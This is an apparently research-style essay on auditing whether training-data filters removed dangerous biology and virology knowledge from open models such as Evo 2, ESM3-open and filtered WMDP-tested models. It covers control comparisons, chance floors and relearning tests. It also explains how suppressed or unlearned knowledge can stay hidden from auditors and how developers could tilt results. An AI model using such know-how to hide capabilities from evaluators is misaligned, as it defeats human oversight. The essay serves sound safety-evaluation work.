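With the choices shown, every outside model makes the filter look at least twice as effective as it was, and Llama more than three times. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the outside models' higher scores to much more training data and better-tuned training settings. By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, training Gemma-3 4B took about four times as much compute as training the control, OLMo-2 7B about eight times and Llama 3.1 8B about 32 times.

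Gemma-3 4B is also smaller than the control, with four billion parameters compared with 6.9 billion. It sets the ceiling nine points too high, although an auditor might expect a smaller model to set it too low.

With the choices hidden, the same Gemma model comes within 0.2 points of the control and gives almost exactly the right effect. That looks like a coincidence, since the other models' estimates of the effect are still too large. An auditor without a control would have two estimates from one reference model, one twice as large as the other, and no way to tell which was right.

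The table also shows roughly how much training after pretraining affects the scores. OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 appear with and without instruction training, and Tülu-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained model. Scores within these three pairs differ by one to four points. When the choices are shown, the outside models score 9 to 21 points above the control, so most of the error comes from pretraining.

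Averaging the six models wouldn't help, because they all err in the same direction on that test, and their average gives an apparent effect of 24 points. The six models also come from only three pretraining runs, so they provide less independent evidence than six separately pretrained models would.

The comparison is still a good positive control. Models with four to eight billion parameters can score between 52% and 65% on these questions, so the questions aren't too hard for a model the size of the filtered one.

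If the filtered model did as well on the biology questions as unfiltered models with similar general knowledge, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that it lacked the biology knowledge.

### Evo 2 has no unfiltered version

Evo 2, the genome model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, has two main versions. The larger has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and the smaller has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion.

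Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe several checks on this exclusion in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2 was worse at predicting the DNA of viruses on a US government list of dangerous agents than the DNA of other viruses, such as those that infect bacteria. Its predictions for mutations in the proteins of human viruses didn't correlate with laboratory measurements. The researchers also compared random sequences with the model's attempts to complete viral proteins.

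These results are consistent with an effective filter, but none of them comes from a comparison with an unfiltered model. The researchers also tested the previous model, Evo 1, which they had trained without the same viruses. The poor scores are evidence that Evo 2 knows little about human viruses, but much weaker evidence that the filter is the reason, since these viruses might be hard to predict even for an unfiltered model. Still, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, presents Evo 2's weakness on human viruses as the result of removing them from the training data.

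Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and tested it on 12 others. For comparison, they trained another copy on 181 viruses that infect bacteria.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a model that guesses evenly among the four DNA bases has a perplexity of 4. On the 12 test viruses, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 after training on bacterial viruses and 3.55 after training on human viruses.

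Evo 2 therefore started only slightly better than guessing. Training one copy on human viruses lowered the loss by about 0.08 nats, and training another on bacterial viruses lowered it by about 0.03, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with viruses. To save compute, Black and colleagues had cut the length of DNA the model could process at once from a million bases to 4,096. They suggest this may have damaged the original model, in which case any further training might have repaired part of the damage.

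They also tested whether the model could pick out mutations that help the virus that causes Covid-19 escape the immune system. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59. The original model and the copy trained on bacterial viruses did no better than chance.

So Evo 2 can probably learn something about human viruses from a small amount of data, but this doesn't show how well it would have done without the filter. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have reached a perplexity of 3.5, in which case the filter made little difference, or 2.5, in which case it made a large one. The retrained copy isn't enough to determine which, because 110 genomes must be far fewer than the filter removed.

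### ESM3-open had a proper control

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) compares ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, with a version trained with the same compute but on unfiltered data. For ESM3-open, the developers removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms and toxins on the US list.

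The test measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. On 28 sets of measurements from viral proteins, the average correlation was 0.28 for the unfiltered version and 0.17 for the filtered version, ESM3-open. On 189 sets from other proteins, the averages were 0.46 and 0.45. The filter therefore lowered the correlation for viral proteins and hardly affected it for other proteins.

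Hayes and colleagues also compared the models with existing tools, so we can check what an auditor would have concluded without the unfiltered version as a control. The unfiltered version did better on viral proteins than ESM2, an older protein model, so an auditor who used ESM2 as the reference would have underestimated the filter's effect. It did worse than EVMutation, a statistical model that researchers fit separately to the relatives of each protein, so an auditor who used EVMutation would have overestimated the effect.

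The auditor might instead have compared ESM3-open's score on viral proteins with its own score on other proteins, much as Brixi and colleagues compared Evo 2's performance on different kinds of virus. The gap for ESM3-open is 0.28, but the unfiltered version also predicts viral proteins less well, with a gap of 0.18. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to the filter would overestimate its effect by about two and a half times. Part of Evo 2's poor performance on dangerous viruses could likewise be unrelated to its filter.

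Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, published ESM3-open's parameters but offers its small, medium and large ESM3 models through an online service. That kind of access could be enough for an audit, because the auditor needs scores from the unfiltered model, and the developer can provide those without letting anyone download it.

### Predicting the missing score from other tests

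Much of the error in these comparisons arises because one model is stronger overall. An auditor can correct for this by using many public models to learn how scores on the retained domain relate to scores on the target domain. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used a related method with about 100 public models to forecast how language models would perform on harder tests.

The auditor gives each unfiltered model both tests and fits a line,

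y = a + b × x,

where x is the score on the retained domain and y is the score on the target domain. Putting the filtered model's retained score into the formula gives the target score expected of an ordinary model with the same general ability. The shortfall is that prediction minus the filtered model's actual target score.

The margin of error for one new model is

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

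where n is the number of public models, s is the typical distance between their scores and the line, and x̄ is their average retained score. The multiplier t is about 2.1 for a 95% margin with 20 models. The last term grows as the filtered model's general ability moves away from the average of the others.

Suppose the lock-picking auditor tests 20 public models, the line predicts 68% for Model F, and the models typically score five points above or below the line. If Model F's general knowledge is about average for the group, the margin is 11 points. Its ceiling is then between 57% and 79%, and its score of 34% is 23 to 45 points below that ceiling. This is good evidence that Model F knows much less about locks than expected from its general knowledge. But if the filter's effect were nine points, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the method couldn't distinguish it from zero.

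Because the control's real score is known, the six outside models in the table can be used for a small test of such predictions. A line fitted to the six predicts a model's score with the choices hidden, based on its score with the choices shown. It predicts 29.4% for the control, which actually scored 36.3%. The weakly filtered model scored 26.8%, so an auditor relying on this prediction would have estimated the filter's effect at 2.6 percentage points instead of 9.5.

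The error isn't surprising, because there were only six models and all of them scored well above the control when the choices were shown. The formula gives a margin of 15 points. But the trial was easy in another respect, since both tests cover the same biology. Predicting knowledge of viruses from knowledge of history and law should be harder.

Using more models would remove only some of this error. Hayes and colleagues' unfiltered model and ESM2 did about equally well on non-viral proteins, so a line would predict the same viral score for both, but the unfiltered model did better on viral proteins. The two had different training data, and ESM2's developers had thinned out similar sequences more aggressively. Two unfiltered models can therefore have the same general ability but different knowledge of the target domain, and such differences limit how precise the method can be.

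Several versions of one pretrained model should count roughly as one, or the margin will look too small. Public models with their own filters pull the line down and hide part of the shortfall. The retained test should avoid subjects close to the target domain, because the filter may have lowered scores on those subjects too, and the line would then predict too low a ceiling.

Before relying on the method, an auditor can test it on developers that didn't filter their training data. The auditor leaves out one developer at a time, predicts its models' target scores from the other developers' models, and records the errors. If the predictions often miss by ten points, a ten-point shortfall in the filtered model is only weak evidence that it never learned the target material.

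### What a release adds to public models

Comparisons with other developers' models are much better for judging whether releasing a model would give people dangerous abilities they don't already have than for checking that the model never learned something. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the most useful one available, whatever its size or training, so the right reference is the best public model or tool.

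Comparing a model with other developers' models can give a different answer from testing whether it is ignorant, because a weak enough model can pass the comparison without any filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored far below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so on this test its release added nothing to what the public already had. The same is true of their unfiltered control, which scored 43% against Llama's 65%.

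The reverse can happen with a very strong model. Suppose a filtered frontier model scores 75% on a test of dangerous knowledge, an unfiltered version would have scored 95%, and the best public model scores 65%. The filter removed a lot, but releasing the model would still give the public access to more dangerous knowledge than the best public model does.

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at risky biology and cybersecurity tasks. It then compared these versions with its own closed model o3 and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to find out whether the release would add much to existing risks. The comparison can't show how much gpt-oss would have known without the filter on its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't publish the number of examples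 or training steps it used, which makes it harder to judge how thorough the training was.

The comparison should also include specialised tools. On the immune-escape test, the copy of Evo 2 that Black and colleagues had trained on human viruses scored 0.59, below the 0.8 scored by EVEscape, an existing tool built for that task. Black and colleagues point out that a single retrained model might help with many other tasks they didn't test, so the auditor needs to compare a range of abilities.

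The result also depends on when the auditor makes the comparison. As public models improve, the same model adds less, although its own knowledge hasn't changed. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores three points above the best public one, each can truthfully say its release added little, but together they have raised the best public score by 15 points.

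## How a model without the knowledge would score

Without a control model, an auditor has only a rough idea of the ceiling, so the verdict depends mostly on the floor, the score that a model without the knowledge would get. With a control, subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels most of what both gained from clues in the test. Without one, any error in the floor becomes an error in the estimate of what the filtered model knows.

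On a four-option test, the floor is usually above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Why a model can beat chance without knowing the subject

Suppose the lock-picking test asks why spool pins make a lock harder to pick. Three options are "They rust quickly", "They are magnetic" and "They are heavier". The fourth is that a spool's narrow waist can catch partway, so the lock feels open before it is. A model that has never read about locks might choose the fourth because it is the longest and most specific. A model that knows some mechanical engineering might work out that a narrow waist can catch on an edge.

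Language models are good at using clues in the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. Larger models tended to do better, so the score to expect from a model without the knowledge probably rises with its size.

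The question contains clues too, even if its subject doesn't exist. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex and had two language models write textbooks and 488 exam questions about it. The models they tested averaged 63.8%, while two physicians who tried 100 of the questions scored 27% each. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 46.5% when given only the answer options and 70.1% when also given the questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to an invented one.

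Reasoning can also make up for missing knowledge, though it helped less than one might expect. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score only to 70.3%. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 newer models on three tests. When the models were shown only the answer options, reasoning improved their scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

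O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that another AI model had rewritten to be wrong. This often raised scores on the biology test, though they had expected it to lower them. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the questions.

The auditor has to decide which of these advantages to include in the floor. Skill at spotting the right option is harmless, because someone who asks a chatbot for help doesn't supply four options with the right one among them. Working out the answer from related knowledge isn't harmless, because the model can pass that answer on. An auditor who wants to know whether the model is dangerous should include only test clues in the floor. An auditor checking whether the filter missed documents should also include whatever a model could work out from the retained data,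 which raises the floor.

### Removing questions with obvious clues

The full WMDP biology test has 1,273 questions. Three models that saw only the answer options, without the questions, scored above the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.79% with the questions, which is less than Llama 3.3 scored without them. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data ends before the test became public. Stronger models can still score far higher. Four recent open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%.

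O'Brien and colleagues started with 1,273 questions and removed the 405 that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20 of the original questions, so luck explains few of the removals.

The 868 remaining questions still contain clues. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's correct answers leaves options-only scores of 33.5% for Llama 3.3, 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 on the remaining questions. These scores may be too low for other models, because the removed questions were ones these three had answered correctly. A fourth model that scored 50% on the full test from the options alone, and 85% on the removed questions, would score about 34% on the rest.

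There may also be clues that none of the three models found. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, the test of choosing plausible continuations, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

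Removing questions this way also discards some that measure knowledge. With the question shown, the unfiltered model scored 73.33% on the 405 removed questions and the weakly filtered model scored 56.79%. That 16.5-point gap is larger than the 9.3-point gap on the 868 questions O'Brien and colleagues kept. If the removed questions had tested only skill at spotting clues, the two models should have scored about the same.

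The 2025 study of reasoning models suggests why they didn't. When models answered from the options alone, they often recalled facts about the options or guessed the missing question. On ARC, a test of grade-school science, when a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time. Answering from the options alone may therefore still require knowledge.

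### What a score of 33.87% means

The weakly filtered model answered 294 of the 868 questions correctly, or 33.87%. Random guessing would get 217 right on average, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) = 0.0147,

or 1.47 percentage points. The model is 8.87 points above chance, which is about six standard errors, so it was almost certainly not guessing at random. The control scored 43.20%, or 18.20 points above chance. By this measure, filtering removed about half of the control's above-chance accuracy.

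An auditor who saw only the 33.87% could reasonably conclude either that knowledge remains or that the model scores about what it could without the knowledge. The score is six standard errors above chance, which rules out random guessing but not the use of clues. Llama 3.3 scores nearly as high, 33.5%, without seeing the questions.

The table shows how the result changes with the floor, assuming that the filtered model and the control have the same one.

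| Assumed floor | Filtered model above floor | Control above floor | Share removed by filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (random guessing) | 8.9 points | 18.2 points | 51% |
| 26.8% (OLMo 2, options only) | 7.0 points | 16.4 points | 57% |
| 28.7% (Llama 4 Scout, options only) | 5.2 points | 14.5 points | 64% |
| 33.5% (Llama 3.3, options only) | 0.3 points | 9.7 points | 96% |

The two models are 9.3 points apart in every row, so an auditor with the control would know that filtering had an effect regardless of where the floor is. Without the control, the auditor has only the second column, where values range from almost zero to nearly nine points.

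Without the knowledge, this model would probably score somewhere in between. The filtered model is about a tenth the size of Llama 3.3, and smaller models tend to be worse at using clues, so 33.5% is probably too high. I suspect the model has some relevant knowledge, perhaps worked out from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues have released the model, so anyone can test this further by running it on the answer options alone.

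### Scoring each answer separately

In the version of the test that never shows the options together, O'Brien and colleagues corrected each answer's probability for length and counted the answer with the highest corrected probability as the model's choice. They removed 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076.

A model that sees each option separately can't compare them, which removes some of the clues. In the 2024 options-only experiments, models that judged each option separately did worse on two of the three tests than models that saw all four together. But a model can still favour an answer that sounds right on its own, so a model without the knowledge may not score exactly 25% here either.

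On this version, the control scored 36.34%, the weakly filtered model 26.77% and the strongly filtered model 24.44%. The standard error at chance is 1.32 points, so the control is more than eight standard errors above chance, the weakly filtered model is 1.3 above, and the strongly filtered model is slightly below chance. The weakly filtered model kept about half of the control's above-chance accuracy on the first version but only 16% on this one.

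One explanation is that much of its 33.87% came from comparing options. Another is that this version is harder, because a model may have learned enough to pick the right answer from a list but not enough to give it the highest probability. The control also did worse here, which fits both explanations.

This version is still better evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because 25% is a more believable score for a model without it and the control clearly scores higher. An auditor without a control would need another model that has the knowledge to show that a higher score is possible.

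Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and another model checks it against the correct one. In their experiments, this grading agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Without options, the floor is close to zero for most questions, so its exact value matters much less. However, each question must have one specific answer, and a weak model may score near zero even if it knows something about the subject.

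### How to estimate a floor

An auditor who has to use multiple-choice questions can estimate the floor in four ways. An estimate that is too high hides knowledge, and one that is too low makes test-taking skill look like knowledge. Since a developer who wants to pass the audit benefits from a high floor, the auditor should choose the methods and run them independently.

**Running the filtered model on the options alone** takes only a few minutes and measures its own skill at using clues. The estimate will be too low if the questions also contain clues, as the Glianorex questions did, and too high if the model uses real knowledge to guess the missing question.

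A simple prompt may also fail to bring out the model's full skill. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 23% on the options from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, with prompting alone, and 41% after they trained it on such options. A model may not use every clue it could learn to use, so 41% isn't a floor either.

An auditor can write questions about something invented, in the same format as the real ones. The lock-picking auditor, for example, could make up a lock, describe how it works in a private document and write questions from that. The filtered model can answer these only by using clues or by analogy with things it knows.

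But invented questions may contain stronger or weaker clues than the real questions do. The Glianorex questions may have been unusually easy to guess because language models wrote them. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 39% on the options from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, but 61% on an imitation that a language model generated. The same people should therefore write the real and invented questions, using the same instructions.

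One way to estimate this score is to test other models that should lack the knowledge, such as smaller models, older models or models whose training data another developer filtered. Smaller models are usually worse at using clues and at reasoning, so they tend to make the estimate too low. A model trained on filtered data may still have learned some of the subject, which would make the estimate too high.

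An old model is a good choice if the subject is newer than its training data, but it may be weak in other ways. For example, *Introducing talkie* compares a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 with a model of the same design trained on modern text. The older model did worse on tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions about things after 1930 only halved the gap. The rest must have come from other differences between the two models or their data.

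It can also be hard to prove that a model could not have known something. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models trained on historical text by measuring how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events were to them. Events after a model's cutoff date were generally more surprising. But the paper warns that this doesn't rule out that later text leaked into the training data, and that a model may have read about an event without being able to recall it.

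**Testing people without training in the subject** helps to identify questions that anyone could answer with common sense. The main weakness is that people's scores can set the floor too low. The physicians scored 27% on the Glianorex questions, and an auditor who used that as the floor would have concluded that the models knew a lot about an organ that doesn't exist.

The result also depends on what people can look up. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices internet access but no AI models. The novices scored 5.1% on a virology test and 10.4% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 22.2% and 31.0% for experts. The scores are low partly because the tests require people to select every correct statement from a list. A random selection from just four statements is right one time in 16. On another virology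 task, novices scored 58.2%, probably because the researchers had given them the key paper. The samples were also small; only ten people took the written tests.

Suppose the lock-picking auditor tries all four methods. Model F scores 29% when it sees only the answer options and 31% on the invented questions. On the real test, a small model from another company scores 27%, and people who know nothing about locks score 26%. The last two scores probably underestimate the floor, for the reasons above, so about 30% is a reasonable estimate. Model F's 34% is about four points higher.

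### How much knowledge a test can miss

Those four points are not statistically significant on a 200-question test, but Model F may still know something about locks. The auditor also needs to know how much knowledge the test could have missed.

If f is the floor and n is the number of questions, the smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

2.49 × √(f × (1 − f) / n),

using a one-sided test at the 5% level. For Model F, with a floor of 30% and 200 questions, this is 8.1 points.

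Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and scores at the floor, f, on the rest. Its expected score is then f + k × (1 − f), so scoring 8.1 points above the floor corresponds to knowing 11.5% of the answers. If Model F knew the answers to 23 of the 200 questions, the test would still miss this one time in five.

A longer test can detect smaller amounts of knowledge. On the 868 biology questions, with a floor of 25%, the smallest detectable gap above the floor is 3.7 points, which corresponds to knowing about 5% of the answers. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 11,600 questions. These figures assume that the auditor knows the floor exactly. If the floor comes from another model's score on a test of the same length, the smallest detectable gap is about 40% larger.

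Knowledge of a narrow topic is especially easy to miss. The WMDP biology test covers six topics. Suppose its 868 questions are split equally among them, and a model knows a quarter of the answers on one topic and nothing about the other five. Its expected score would be only 3.1 points above the floor, and the test would miss this about three times in ten. If one topic is much more dangerous than the rest, the auditor should write more questions about it and report its score separately.

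A non-significant result can leave large effects possible, as a study of people shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet. Four of 77 people with AI help completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. The difference was not significant, but the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

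A developer who claims that a model lacks the knowledge should therefore have to show that its score is below the floor plus a margin, with both fixed before the test. This works like equivalence testing, except that only the upper limit matters. On the version of the biology test that scores each answer separately, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 29.0% for the weakly filtered model and 26.6% for the strongly filtered one. With a floor of 25%, only the strongly filtered model passes at a margin of three percentage points, but both pass at a margin of five.

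On the 868 questions with the options shown, the weakly filtered model's upper limit is 36.5%. With a five-point margin, it fails if the floor is 25% but passes if the floor is 33.5%. A developer who could choose the floor after seeing the score could therefore decide the result.

The margin should depend on how much knowledge would be dangerous. With a floor of 25%, a model can learn about 7% of the answers and still score within a five-point margin. That may be acceptable if those answers are textbook facts, but not if they include the steps that someone building a weapon would find hardest.

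## Tests that need only the audited model

A model without the knowledge would score at the floor, but a model with the knowledge can too. Suppose the lock-picking company's filter missed thousands of documents, and the company then used unlearning to suppress what Model F had learned from them. Model F might still score 34%. The claim that it never learned the subject would be false, and anyone with the parameters might be able to restore the knowledge with little effort. Later training could also have taught Model F to give wrong answers about locks.

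An auditor can look for hidden knowledge by changing a copy of the model and testing it again, or by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers designed most of these tests for unlearned models, so there is less evidence about how they work on filtered ones. The tests don't require a control model, but the auditor needs either the model's parameters or a developer willing to run the tests.

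### Training on unrelated text

The auditor trains a copy of the model on text unrelated to the target domain, then repeats the target test. For example, the auditor might train the copy on text about cathedrals and test it on lock picking. The text can't teach lock picking, so if the score rises, the knowledge was probably already in the parameters and the training removed whatever was blocking it. If the model lacks the knowledge, its score should stay the same.

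O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on their filtered models and on models that had learned biology before circuit breaking suppressed it. They trained both kinds on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, while the suppressed models' scores quickly recovered. WikiText may include a few articles on biology, but these could only have raised the scores, so they don't weaken the result for the filtered models.

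The test is also cheap. It used the same settings as O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step runs on biology papers, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those runs costs about $50. But O'Brien and colleagues tried the test on only two closely related suppression methods. An unchanged score is good evidence against suppression that breaks as easily as circuit breaking, but suppression that is harder to break might survive the test.

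A rise is harder to interpret, because further training can improve skills that the target test also requires. Maiwald and colleagues further trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on non-viral mutation measurements, all of which the filter allowed, and its score on viral mutations still rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. An auditor who treated every rise as evidence of hidden knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the filtered model had trained on viral proteins.

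The auditor can avoid this mistake by checking whether other scores also rise. The same training raised the filtered model's score on non-viral proteins by roughly 0.06, close to the rise of 0.073 on viral ones. It also raised the unfiltered model's viral score by about 0.05. This looks like a general improvement at predicting mutations. If only the viral score had risen, hidden knowledge would have been a better explanation. The lock-picking auditor should therefore retest Model F on plumbing and carpentry as well as locks. Plain articles are also safer training text than exam questions, because they give the model less practice at the test.

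Image classifiers are a more extreme example. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes ten classifiers trained from scratch, each without one of ten image classes. All scored 0% on the missing class. After a relearning procedure that doesn't use the original training images, they scored between 12% and 54%, with an average of 33%. Classifiers that had learned the class and then lost it through fine-tuning averaged 32% after the same procedure. Unlike training on unrelated text, this procedure targets the missing class, but the result shows that a model that never learned something can improve as much as one that learned it and then lost it.

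### Teaching half of the facts

The auditor can also train a copy of the model on some facts from the target domain and test it on others. For example, the lock-picking auditor could train a copy of Model F on the answers to 100 of the 200 questions, then test it on the other 100. If the model knew the right answers but had been giving wrong ones, this training should get it to answer correctly. If it lacks the knowledge, and the first 100 answers don't help with the rest, its score on the rest should stay at the floor.

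Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced this test for unlearned models. They measured the result with

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught facts) / (original model's accuracy on the same facts),

where both models have first trained on the taught facts. For information that the models had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88%, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information without removing it.

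The test can also give the opposite result. One of Deeb and Roger's four datasets consisted of random names and birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a blog post about the paper, that the first version listed some names twice with different birthdays. When they fixed this and repeated the experiment, they couldn't recover any of the unlearned birthdays. Random birthdays are ideal for this test because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help to guess another's.

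An auditor of a filtered model can't calculate a recovery rate, because that requires the original model's accuracy. The auditor has to compare the score on the untaught questions with the floor, which the training may have raised. Chandak and colleagues found that training on answer options can make a model much better at picking the right one without seeing the question. The lock-picking auditor can measure this effect by running the same procedure on the questions about an invented lock. If the score on untaught questions rises from 31% to 36% for the invented lock and from 34% to 38% for real ones, the auditor has no evidence of hidden knowledge. A rise to 60% for real locks alone would be strong evidence of it.

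Splitting the test also makes it less sensitive. With 100 questions and a floor of 30%, the smallest gap that the auditor would detect 80% of the time is 11.4 points, compared with 8.1 points for 200 questions. The auditor can recover most of the lost sensitivity by training a second copy on the other half and combining the results, so that each question is untaught in one of the two copies.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact kind on a filtered language model, but O'Brien and colleagues did something similar. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 biology questions correctly, then applied the same change while testing it on other questions. The filtered models' scores rose when all four options were shown together, but not when each option was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change made the models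 better at using test-taking tricks. An auditor who teaches half the facts should therefore score the options separately too, or ask for written answers.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments also come close to this design. They trained the filtered model on 13 viral experiments as well as the non-viral ones, then tested it on 18 viral experiments with unrelated proteins. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.236. Training on the non-viral experiments alone gave a score only 0.022 lower, so most of the rise did not come from learning about viruses.

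After the same training, the unfiltered model scored about 0.299. Dividing 0.236 by 0.299 gives the filtered model a recovery rate of 79%, although it had no viral knowledge to recover. The comparison with Deeb and Roger's 88% is rough, since one figure comes from correlations and the other from accuracy. But it shows that a high recovery rate can be misleading when a model can work out part of the answer from other things it learned.

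It is best to split a subject into parts such that learning one teaches the model little about the others. Virus families may be suitable parts. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data of their 650-million-parameter models, predictions for the remaining families hardly changed. Their retraining without the retroviruses could have tested whether families are suitable, but they didn't report results for the retroviruses separately.

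The wording of the questions also matters. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a model that had never learned the facts. Some unlearned models matched it on the phrasings used during unlearning. On new phrasings of the same facts, their loss averaged 2.82 nats lower than that model's, so they gave the right answers about 17 times as much probability. An auditor should therefore ask about each untaught fact in several ways, including some that the developer hasn't seen.

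### Measuring the cost of relearning

If knowledge is still in the parameters, a little training on the target domain should bring it back. A model that never had the knowledge should need more training, because it has to learn it from the new text. The auditor trains a copy of the model on the target domain and counts the tokens the copy needs to reach a chosen score. As with a control model, the auditor must then guard or delete the copy.

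The table compares two studies that counted training only until the model matched an unfiltered model's loss on the target domain. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern.

| Study | Model | Target-domain tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues (biology, 254 million parameters) | Unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
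| | Filtered, biology only | 85 million |
| | Filtered, biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi (medicine, 1.03 billion parameters) | Filtered by document | 0.10 million |
| | Filtered by document, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Filtered by token | 0.23 million |
| | Filtered by document, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

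Shilov and colleagues found, as expected, that the unlearned model needed about a seventh as many biology tokens as the filtered ones. An auditor who knew both figures could easily tell which kind of model they had.

The number of tokens means little by itself, though. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens, far fewer than Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still hadn't caught up after 305 million. The studies used different models, subjects and measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, but their unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages. The filtered model may therefore have closed much of the gap just by learning how biomedical papers are written.

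All three studies used an unfiltered model to decide when relearning was complete. An auditor without one must choose another endpoint, such as a score of 60% on the lock-picking test or the score at which a retrained copy stops improving. A fixed score is simpler, and the auditor can set it at a level of ability that experts would consider dangerous.

The auditor also needs to know how quickly a model that never learned the subject would reach the target score. To estimate this, the auditor could write detailed documents about the invented lock, train another copy on them, and count the tokens it needs to reach the same score on questions about that lock. Some subjects are easier to learn than others, so I would pay attention only to a large difference, like the sevenfold one in Shilov and colleagues' results.

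Fast relearning doesn't prove that a model had hidden knowledge. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter models, filtering hurt performance most on human viruses outside the biosecurity control lists. Yet the filtered model caught up on these by the first checkpoint of retraining, after at most 131 million tokens and about $2 of computing. Catching up on viruses that infect bacteria took at least seven times as long. The human group is mainly retroviruses, which may simply be easy to learn.

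Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model never learned something either. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with generators trained from scratch without the unwanted images, after briefly training both kinds on those images. For handwritten digits, the unlearned generators produced fewer of the unwanted images than the generator trained from scratch, so an auditor judging by relearning speed would have wrongly concluded that they had never been trained on them. For photographs of faces, the unlearned generators produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as many, and the auditor would have been right to conclude that they had.

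Developers can also slow relearning on purpose. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, filters out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of them. At 1.03 billion parameters, a DETER model needed over 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model trained with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed about three times as many. Each model came from a single pretraining run, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

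The DETER model did worse on medical questions than the filtered one before relearning began, so it may have known somewhat less. But ordinary training had excluded the same documents for both models, so a 20-fold difference in what they knew seems unlikely. Most of the extra training the DETER model needed was probably due to resistance to learning. Glarou and Jaggi also suggest that, without the filter, a larger model might keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression. Such a model could relearn slowly even though it already knew the subject. A developer who used this method also couldn't truthfully claim that the model had never trained on the withheld data.

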